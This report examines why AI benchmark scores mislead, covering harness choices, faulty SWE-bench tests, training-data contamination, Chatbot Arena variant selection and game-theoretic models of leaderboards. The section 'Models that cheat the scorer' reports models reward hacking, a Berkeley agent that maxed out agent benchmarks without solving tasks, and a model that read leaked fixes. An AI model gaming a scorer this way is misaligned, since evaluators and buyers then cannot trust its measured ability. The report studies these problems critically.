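Scores also depend on which company hosts the model, since anyone may host an open one. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cites an Epoch AI chart in which GLM-4.6 got about 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond through the best hosts and less than 40 per cent through the worst. Much of that gap arose because some hosts rejected requests when they were busy or cut answers short. The testers counted these failures as wrong answers, which they avoid doing in the scores they publish. An outsider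 may therefore get a lower score than the developer announced because the host was unreliable.

Leaving out tasks that won't run has a smaller and subtler effect. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70 per cent of those 477 but would have failed the other 23, its score on all 500 would be 66.8 per cent.

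The largest recent harness effect was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, published two scores for the same OpenAI model on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarised long conversations instead of leaving the model to manage them.

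| Reasoning effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI reported the 99.9 per cent in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW, compared it with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and the 99.9 per cent came from a different one. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points. The other 37 points of the apparent 92-point rise come from changing the harness.

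OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness was unfair to its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI uses both settings in its products, so it can fairly argue that the higher score is closer to what a customer would get. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it is the same for every developer, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should cope with such a minimal set-up.

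This looks more like a disagreement about what to measure than an attempt to game the test. The settings were not special to ARC-AGI-3, and an outside body ran the comparison and published both results. Comparing scores across harnesses was the misleading step. ARC Prize now labels and reports both. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* takes a simpler approach and runs every model in the same set-up. That allows a fair comparison but may underrate a model whose developer designed it for different tools. Epoch AI warns in its article that developers who instead fit a harness to each model may end up fitting it to the benchmark.

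### Tests that mark work wrongly

A scoring program can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for scoring the MATH benchmark gave the benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70 per cent, and they worked with its developers to correct it in 2025. Such a fault makes every model look worse, so the rise in scores after a correction could be mistaken for an improvement in the models.

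The way SWE-bench was built creates a harder problem. Its makers took resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the old code and writes a fix, which is then checked with the tests that came with the human fix. The programmers wrote those tests to check their own change and had no reason to make them accept every other correct one.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a cleaner version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. It abandoned that version eighteen months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI judged 59.4 per cent of the problems materially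 flawed.

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix with any other name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. One human fix had dealt with three bugs. The model saw the report of only one, but the tests checked all three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had assorted other faults.

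The 59.4 per cent figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to have faults. The 82 or so flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the full benchmark. The 362 problems it did not audit may contain more faults, including tests that pass bad work.

Most of these faults lower scores. They can still help a score rise more than capability does, because a model trained on the human fix can reproduce names and extra requirements that the report leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Short leaked facts like this helped the models in Singh's experiment. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the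 previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. The model may have solved some of the 31 by guessing well.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each model could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. OpenAI didn't publish how often this happened or how many points it added to scores, so the evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work. Its reasons for retiring the benchmark are still sound.

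OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice five months later. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In a July 2026 audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4 per cent). Engineers, with five reviewing each flagged task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

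Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, which means it passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 on the engineers' count. Some of these passes may be undeserved because incomplete tests let unfinished work through. The engineers reported this fault more often than any other, in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the agents found it in 4.1 per cent. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement correctly or remembered the original fix.

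In both audits, a developer was examining a test that customers use to judge it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open models, look better than they are. The first audit's sample also favoured OpenAI because it was drawn from tasks OpenAI's model had failed, which could uncover excuses for failures but few undeserved passes. Yet OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model and publicly retracted its recommendation, which a purely self-serving auditor would be unlikely to do.

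Outsiders could settle more of this if they could repeat the audits. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can rescore the models on only the sound tasks. He wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail that lists what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and the score on any cleaner subset. Developers already disclose some of this. The launch materials for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both mention signs of memorisation in footnotes, though the companies continued to advertise the scores.

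### Models that cheat the scorer

During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get a high mark without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, caught o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward hacking in 2025. On certain tasks where the model could see how the marking worked, it happened in every run. The Berkeley team built an agent that scored at or near 100 per cent on six prominent agent benchmarks without solving any of the tasks.

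The Berkeley agent's builders were looking for weaknesses, so it shows what is possible. Models also find such weaknesses on their own. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench by reading the human fixes in later versions of the projects' code, which its testers had left in place. Leaving them there appears to have been a configuration mistake, but the score attracted a lot of attention before anyone noticed.

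Testers usually detect cheating by reading the record of what the model did, and then have to decide how to score the runs in which it cheated. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 8 of 20 runs, cheats in 6 and fails in 6. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the testers discard the cheated runs, the rate is 8 out of 14, or 57 per cent.

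A model's score can depend heavily on how evaluators treat runs in which it cheated. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it treated those runs. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The lowest figure must come from counting cheating as failure, and the highest from counting it as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

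Some remedies are simple. Epoch AI says in *SWE-bench Verified* that, for its own runs, it blocks network access and deletes all code history after the original bug report. These steps prevent known ways of gaming the benchmark, but testers still have to read the records to find new ones.

### Who can see the questions

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and that the two organisations kept this quiet until the o3 announcement. OpenAI could also see many of the problems and solutions, and its promise not to train on them was only verbal. Epoch AI later said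 that it should have been more open, and that it had kept back some problems for checking.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public, and it scored about 10 per cent when Epoch AI tested it. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing time, and noted that its own test used a newer and larger set of problems. OpenAI said it had tuned the public version for speed and everyday use, so customers received a different model from the one in the announcement.

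Branford and Kraft think that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. It certainly deprived readers of a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The fall to 10 per cent is, if anything, slight evidence against that. Recalling a memorised answer takes little computing time, so if the model had learned the answers, a version that used less computing time would probably have kept much of its advantage. The difference in problem sets makes this inference uncertain. The best test would be to compare o3's results on the problems OpenAI could see with its results on equally hard ones that Epoch AI had kept back.

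## How much can a developer gain by choosing which scores to publish?

A developer that has never seen a benchmark's questions can still raise its published score by testing several versions of a model and announcing only the best result. It usually has several versions to choose from, because the last stage of training tends to produce models that differ slightly in their data or settings. The gain depends on how many versions the developer tests and how much chance affects each score.

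### The best of N

Suppose a developer has N variants, each with a true score of 70. Each test result includes a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The results will average about 70, but the highest will usually be above that.

| Variants tested (N) | Expected gain from publishing the best, in standard deviations | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
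| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 74.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 74.5 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. Ten variants add 3.1 points, and another seventeen add only 0.9. Halving the test's error would halve every gain in the table. Errors that affect all the variants equally, such as a faulty question that none of them can pass, don't add to the gain because they don't create differences between the scores.

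All ten scores are real, so the developer can truthfully announce that its model scored 73. The number misleads because readers take it for the result of a single test, and a second test of the same variant would give 70 on average. A reader who knew N and the size of the error could subtract the expected gain. Without N, the reader faces the problem of withheld evidence, where outsiders don't know how many results exist.

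### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that its organisers later renamed LMArena and now call Arena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site calls each comparison a battle and converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank sports players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

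probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning a vote. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has a 64 per cent chance, and one rated 400 points above has a 91 per cent chance. The site's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

Unlike a simple count of wins, this method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. It can also compare two models that never met, as long as a chain of battles connects them. It assumes that the kinds of request stay much the same and that each model's votes are a fair sample of how it performs. Selection breaks the second assumption, because the software treats the published variant's votes as an ordinary sample even though the developer kept that variant partly because its votes were lucky.

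*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard error of about 347/√n points for a rating based on n votes against equally strong opponents. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 after 1,000. A developer that tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score can therefore expect to gain about 13 points at 3,000 votes each, or 22 at 1,000.

A gain of 13 points raises a model's chance of beating an equal opponent only from 50 to just under 52 per cent, but it can change the model's rank. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's first-placed model beat the twentieth in only 58 per cent of battles, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points. If the models in between were evenly spaced, 13 points would move a model up about four places.

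### The dispute over "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles and audited 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the thirteen authors worked for the AI company Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere had entered its own models in the Arena. They disclose this and explain that they started the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

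To find private variants, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. On the main leaderboard, 27 identified themselves as Meta's and 10 as Google's. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The counts are approximate because models sometimes get their origins wrong. Meta also had the most reason to test during this period, because it was about to launch its Llama 4 models. Singh and colleagues never saw the variants' private scores, so they could show that Meta could have chosen among 27 results but not how much it gained.

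The paper estimates the possible gain by simulation but gives two different figures. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. By the best-of-N arithmetic, the first figure requires scores with a standard deviation of 65 points and the second requires 27, so they can't both come from the same simulation. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier version, which the organisers had criticised.

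LMArena nearly agrees with Singh and colleagues on how much a developer can gain from luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* simulates identical variants and puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The best-of-N table gives 14 points for that case, and a rougher formula in Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7.

They disagree about variants that really differ. At 3,000 votes each, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points, compared with the 27 behind the 50-point figure. Nearly all of that gain would come from how much voters like the variants, and more votes would not remove it. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that appears to be the organisers' technical analysis, calls this gain harmless because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is right if voters prefer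 the more useful model. But if a variant wins votes through flattery or a chatty style, testing 27 variants helps the developer find the one voters like best, and its high rating will be stable but misleading.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap. They do, but a developer that can choose between two scores will still publish the luckier one. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant.

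Another complaint was about data. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena can see every request visitors send to that model, and many requests are repeated. For example, 7.3 per cent of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from the Arena.

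| Share of Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena objects that a language model judged these contests instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings have agreed closely with the Arena's, but agreement across existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of request. The small drop in MMLU scores doesn't prove that the model failed to improve, because a model could get better at answering visitors' requests without learning more facts.

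The two sides also argued about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could submit several. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. They also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though only 47 were officially listed as retired. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January. It also says that open models' share of battles is 40.9 per cent, not the 8.8 per cent it attributes to the paper. The paper's estimates are 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent for models whose weights are public under more restrictive licences. Together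 these make 38.6 per cent, so the disagreement over this figure is mostly about which models count as open.

LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's September policy (2025) extended the mark to every model with votes from before its release, but required only "enough" fresh votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, allowed developers to list a model shortly before its release if they confirmed in writing that the public would get an identical one.

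The newest version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and promises a public list of all retired models. It limits the number of private variants only by the site's capacity. Developers do not have to publish the variants' scores and can withdraw an unreleased model before voting is complete.

Fresh votes fully remove the lucky gain only if they replace the earlier votes. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 earlier ones leaves three fifths of that gain, or about 8 of the 13 points. The policy does not specify whether the earlier votes still count.

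### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, which entered the Arena in second place. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse to them than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the Arena version was slightly different from the one people could use, and was "optimized for conversationality".

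Meta had submitted a model named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Its launch announcement said that an experimental chat version had earned the rating, but a reader could easily miss what that meant. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the organisers wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. They released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection and added the public version to the site, where it came 32nd.

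Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He said early technical problems at the companies hosting the model caused the uneven quality users reported. Neither point explains the gap between the two versions on the leaderboard. The rating was genuine, but readers applied it to a different model from the one tested, so the episode is closer to misreporting than to selective reporting.

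Branford and Kraft quote a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. They treat this as an admission of manipulation, but in the short remark they quote, LeCun doesn't name the benchmarks or give the size of the effect.

The practice he describes would inflate scores more than choosing one variant. Suppose a developer has four equally good variants and five benchmarks with independent errors. If it picks the variant with the best average, its scores will be 0.46 standard deviations too high on average. If it picks the best variant separately for each benchmark, the scores will be about 1.03 too high on average, and no single model will have achieved all five.

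### Why near-copies help even when every score is public

A developer can also gain by submitting many models, even if it hides nothing. Hays and colleagues study developers that publish every model they submit, including near-copies such as successive saved versions from one training run. Each developer wants first place on some list, such as all models, open models or cheap models, and cares only about its best entry on that list.

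An extra copy of a model gives its developer another chance at first place, because the copy is rated on its own votes, which vary by chance. It also adds a competitor, which slightly shifts the estimated ratings of all the other models. Hays and colleagues prove that this shift becomes small as votes accumulate. In a large enough field, a developer therefore gains by entering another copy of any model that has a real chance of coming first but isn't certain to. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of winning. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36 per cent.

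They then simulated votes, treating the ratings on Arena's site on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. With one extra copy, some models rose seven places or more. The gains were larger on lists such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer. The simulation shows how much developers could gain, but not whether any of them do this.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Every developer must rank its own models, and no model can receive a higher rating than one its developer placed above it. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the votes give the first 1,190 and the second 1,215, the rule cuts the second to 1,190. If the scores are reversed, both stand. Either way, the developer's best rating is the one the first copy earned, so it gains nothing by submitting the second.

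The rule comes with two main guarantees:

- A developer can gain very little by doing anything other than submitting each distinct model once. The most it can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes for each pair of models.
- If developers rank their own models correctly, the largest error in any model's rating cannot increase.

Developers may have reasons to rank their models incorrectly. Suppose a developer's closed model is slightly better than its open one but has no chance of ranking first overall, while the open model might top the open list. If the developer ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky rating for it would also lower the open one, so the developer will name the open one as better. Applying the rule separately within each list removes this incentive. A developer may also not know which of its models is better, so another version of the rule ignores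 the developer's order once the votes clearly separate two models.

### Choosing the rows and columns of a launch table

When a developer launches a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model with rivals on several benchmarks, and it chooses both the rivals and the benchmarks. Suppose that two models are equally good and each independently has an even chance of winning each of twelve benchmarks. The first model has a 61 per cent chance of winning at least six, which would let its developer publish a six-row table in which the model wins every row. The second model's developer has the same chance of being able to publish a table that shows the opposite, and neither table would contain a false score.

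Leaving out a strong rival has a similar effect and requires no testing. A developer can also try several settings on its own model but copy a single published score for each rival. With five equally good settings, it gains 1.16 standard deviations this way, in addition to any real advantage from a better harness.

Developers don't always use this freedom fully. Anthropic's table gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks independently, got 60 per cent. The difference favours Anthropic, but it is smaller than the standard error of a score near 60 per cent on a 100-task benchmark, which is about 5 points. OpenAI published a table in which Astra trails on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. One likely reason is that readers would have noticed if OpenAI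 had left out such a famous benchmark.

### Should developers have to publish everything?

Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. If three variants are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes, the expected gain from luck is only about 5 points. But a limit on simultaneous tests does not limit the total, since a developer could test three variants this week and another three the next. Singh and colleagues also ask developers to disclose how many variants they tested in all, which would let readers correct for the gain from luck themselves.

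Developers have a reasonable case for testing privately. A developer may want to learn what people think of an unfinished model without revealing its plans, which Singh and colleagues accept as legitimate. If every test became public, some developers would probably test less and release worse models. Others would hire their own panels of voters, and no leaderboard could count the variants tested there. Publishing the private scores only after launch would address most of developers' concern about revealing their plans.

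Hays and colleagues note that private testing gives no lucky advantage if the public rating uses only votes collected after release. An organiser could easily adopt this change alone, although new models would wait longer for a reliable rating. Hays and colleagues even see private testing as useful under their own rule, because it helps developers rank their own models correctly.

New votes would not have changed the result for the experimental Maverick, because voters did prefer it. Requiring the tested model to be the one released would have prevented that mismatch, but it would not stop a developer from releasing the crowd-pleasing variant to everybody.

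## Do benchmark rankings survive when every developer optimises for them?

A benchmark can exaggerate every model's ability and still rank the models correctly. Suppose three models would solve 60, 55 and 50 per cent of a set of fresh problems. If each developer's preparation adds 10 points on the published benchmark, the scores are 70, 65 and 60. A buyer can still use these scores to pick the best model, though it will solve fewer fresh problems than its score suggests. If the preparation instead adds 2, 10 and 14 points, the scores are 62, 65 and 64, and the best model comes last.

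Inflation therefore changes the ranking only when it differs between models by more than the real gaps between them. Evidence that developers optimise for a benchmark, or that models were trained on its questions, doesn't by itself show that the ranking is wrong.

### The case for trusting the order

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

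Rankings have sometimes held up when scores did not. For years researchers competed on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images by the same procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on these, but the order of the models barely changed. Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen later built a collection deliberately unlike ImageNet, and the ranking held there too.

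Language model rankings may be less stable than rankings on older benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Incentives* that older benchmarks came with a fixed training set that everybody had to use. A language model benchmark usually supplies only the test, so each developer decides what to train on and how closely to target the questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that rankings often vary substantially even across related tasks.

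There may also be no single correct ranking. One model can be better at code and another at reading images, and any overall ranking has to weigh one skill against the other. Hardt himself made a version of this point in 2024, when he and Guanhua Zhang argued that the more varied a benchmark's tasks are, the more its overall ranking depends on things that should not matter.

### A contest over rank

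Chen and colleagues modelled a benchmark designer and several developers, all of whom can optimise for the same benchmark. Each developer's model has a latent quality, θ, which represents its general capability. The developers know one another's θ, but the designer does not.

1. The designer chooses how much tuning, Δ, to give every model before the test. On ordinary benchmarks Δ is zero.
2. The developers see Δ and simultaneously choose how much extra practice, e, to give their own models.
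3. Each model gets a score that depends on θ and on its total practice, Δ + e. The designer ranks the models by score.
4. A developer in place r receives a reward R_r, which never rises as one goes down the table, and pays c(e) for its practice. Its payoff is R_r − c(e).

The designer wants the whole ranking to match the order of θ, at the least cost in tuning.

The results assume that a better model scores higher than a worse one after the same amount of practice. They also assume that each further step of practice helps less than the last, with scores levelling off, and that the extra practice a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

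The ranking is correct if the developers reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them would gain by changing its own choice alone. A worse model could not stay above a better one, because the better model's developer could take the higher place with less effort than the other would need to keep it. In equilibrium, nobody practises on the benchmark. The developer in last place gains nothing from practice unless it passes another, so it does none. The developer above it then has nobody to stay ahead of, so it does not practise, and the same reasoning applies to each developer further up the ranking.

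But often there is no equilibrium. Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 4. Developer B's model is slightly worse than developer A's, but B can practise enough to overtake A at a cost of 2. B does so because it gains 6 by spending 2. A then practises enough to retake first place. B is second again despite having spent 2, so it either spends more or gives up. If B gives up, A can stop practising too, which returns both to where they started. If overtaking A cost B 7, more than the 6 it would gain, B would not practise at all.

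In general, an equilibrium exists only if, for every place r below first,

c(practice needed to pass the model above) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r

A ranking becomes unstable if even one developer, anywhere in the table, can overtake another with little effort and gain a large reward by doing so. The paper's theorem shows that large differences in reward cause this instability, although two remarks in the paper mistakenly attribute it to small ones. Rewarding only first place concentrates the incentive to overtake at the top, while rewards that decline smoothly with rank weaken it throughout the table. Overtaking takes the least effort when models have nearly equal scores, which happens both on old benchmarks that are easy for every leading model and on new ones that are nearly impossible for all of them.

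Chen and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are more likely to fail because developers never stop practising for them than because the ranking settles into a wrong order. This is only partly reassuring, because their theorem does not establish how often the ranking is wrong while developers keep overtaking one another, and a buyer may have to choose during that time. The theorem also assumes that each developer settles on one fixed level of practice and that chance does not affect scores.

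### Tuning every model before the test

In this model, the designer can remedy the problem by setting Δ above zero, which means giving every model the same practice on the benchmark's own training material before testing it. The same treatment removed most of the newer models' lead in the experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Chen and colleagues add that it weakens the incentive to practise privately. Once every model has practised, more practice improves scores only a little, so passing a rival takes more effort and fewer developers will find it worth trying. With enough equal tuning, the condition holds for every place and no developer practises privately.

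One study tested five models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. It used model size as a proxy for latent quality. The researchers trained each model further, fitted a curve to its scores and calculated the fewest extra training steps that would change the ranking. The result was 18 steps when the models had not first been tuned equally, and 384,668 when each had first been tuned for 3,000 steps.

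The second number is an extrapolation, because the curves rest on only 3,000 steps of actual training. The direction of the result is more secure than its size. Chen and colleagues also calculate that very little tuning may be needed. For the pair of models that was hardest to keep in order, they suppose that the higher place is worth 1,000 steps of effort, and find that about 4 steps of equal tuning would deter the lower model. Their formula is

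tuning needed ≈ (1,000 / 13.7)^γ

where 13.7 is the number of steps the lower model needs to catch up without any tuning, and γ compares how fast the two models learn from practice. In this pair γ was 0.33, because the larger model learned about three times as fast. Rival developers' best models may be much closer in size and skill. If they learned equally fast, γ would be 1 and the same formula would give 73 steps, which is still cheap.

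Access remains a bigger obstacle than cost, because organisers usually can't tune commercial models. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that equal tuning may mix up a model's general ability with its capacity to adapt, and call the method useful but imperfect. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* removes one practical difficulty, the need for training examples, with a form of equal preparation that brings rankings into agreement.

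### When nobody gains by cleaning the data

Practising for a benchmark costs a developer money, but leaked test questions may come free with text from the web, and the developer then has to pay to remove them. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) measured how such questions affect benchmark scores when they trained a set of French and English language models at Inria, a French research institute.

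One team first chose training text for the quality of its writing, without the usual preference for educational pages. The resulting models trailed others of similar size on benchmarks, although a language model used to judge writing samples tended to rank theirs higher. The team then continued training on a mixture that deliberately included benchmark test sets. Scores rose to competitive levels, even on some benchmarks left out of the mixture, but the writing became moderately worse. Even when test sets made up 75 per cent of the mixture, the models beat other open ones only by a reasonable margin.

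Godey and colleagues also found that programs that select high-quality web text tend to score leaked benchmark questions very highly, so filtering for quality can increase the share of these questions in the training text.

Godey and colleagues treat contamination as a game between developers, and argue that the field's incentives favour it. In an example with invented numbers, two developers each have training text that contains test questions. Removing the questions directly lowers a developer's payoff by 1 and lowers its score by 5 points. Each point of lead over the rival adds 1 to the payoff, and readers can't tell who has cleaned their data. Each developer therefore does better by leaving the questions in, whatever its rival does.

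| Payoff to one developer | Rival leaves the questions in | Rival removes them |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the questions in | 0 | 5 |
| It removes them | −6 | −1 |

Each developer does better by leaving the questions in, whatever its rival does. Even an agreement to both remove them would not benefit the developers, because each would lose 1 and their relative position would stay the same. Only readers would gain from the more accurate scores, and they have no part in the decision.

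A developer benefits from removing leaked test questions from its training text if doing so brings more than 6 in other gains. Buyers might pay extra for a model whose training text an outsider had searched for such questions, or the expected penalty for leaving them in might exceed 6. A fresh test would also change this calculation, because points gained from leaked questions would no longer count.

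The ranking survives in this example because both developers leave the test questions in their training data and gain the same 5 points. It would not survive if one developer had collected many more copies of the test than the other.

### How many datasets must a developer train on?

Many benchmarks combine dozens of datasets, and a developer can take first place by cheating on only some of them. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) worked out how many in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* They treat each dataset as a voter that ranks the models, so training on a dataset's test questions is like bribing a voter to move one candidate to the top of the ballot.

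Whether rankings survive depends on how the benchmark combines scores across datasets. Under a plain average, a few large gains can put a model first. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 4 points across 57 subjects, or 228 points in total. If training on a subject lifts its score from 70 to 100, the model can take the lead by training on eight subjects. A median ranks models by their middle score, so the developer has to get more than half of the model's subject scores above the best rival median. Pairwise majority puts a model first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half of the datasets. Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. A gain of 30 points then helps no more than a gain of 1 if both take the model past the same rivals.

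For each model, Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest number of datasets that would bring it to first place. They did this for MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, and for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks.

| Rule | MMLU: datasets a typical model needs | MMLU: models that need five or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard: datasets a typical model needs | BIG-Bench Hard: models that need five or fewer |
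|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 (28%) | 14% | 13 (54%) | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9% | 12 (50%) | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 5% | 12 (50%) | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 5% | 22 (92%) | 0.49% |

"Typical" here means the median across all the models, including many weak ones that nobody would try to push into first place. The columns for five datasets or fewer give a better indication of the real danger. On MMLU, 5 per cent of 22 models is one model, which must be the one already in first place. So no challenger could win by training on five subjects under pairwise majority or mean win rate, but two could under the average.

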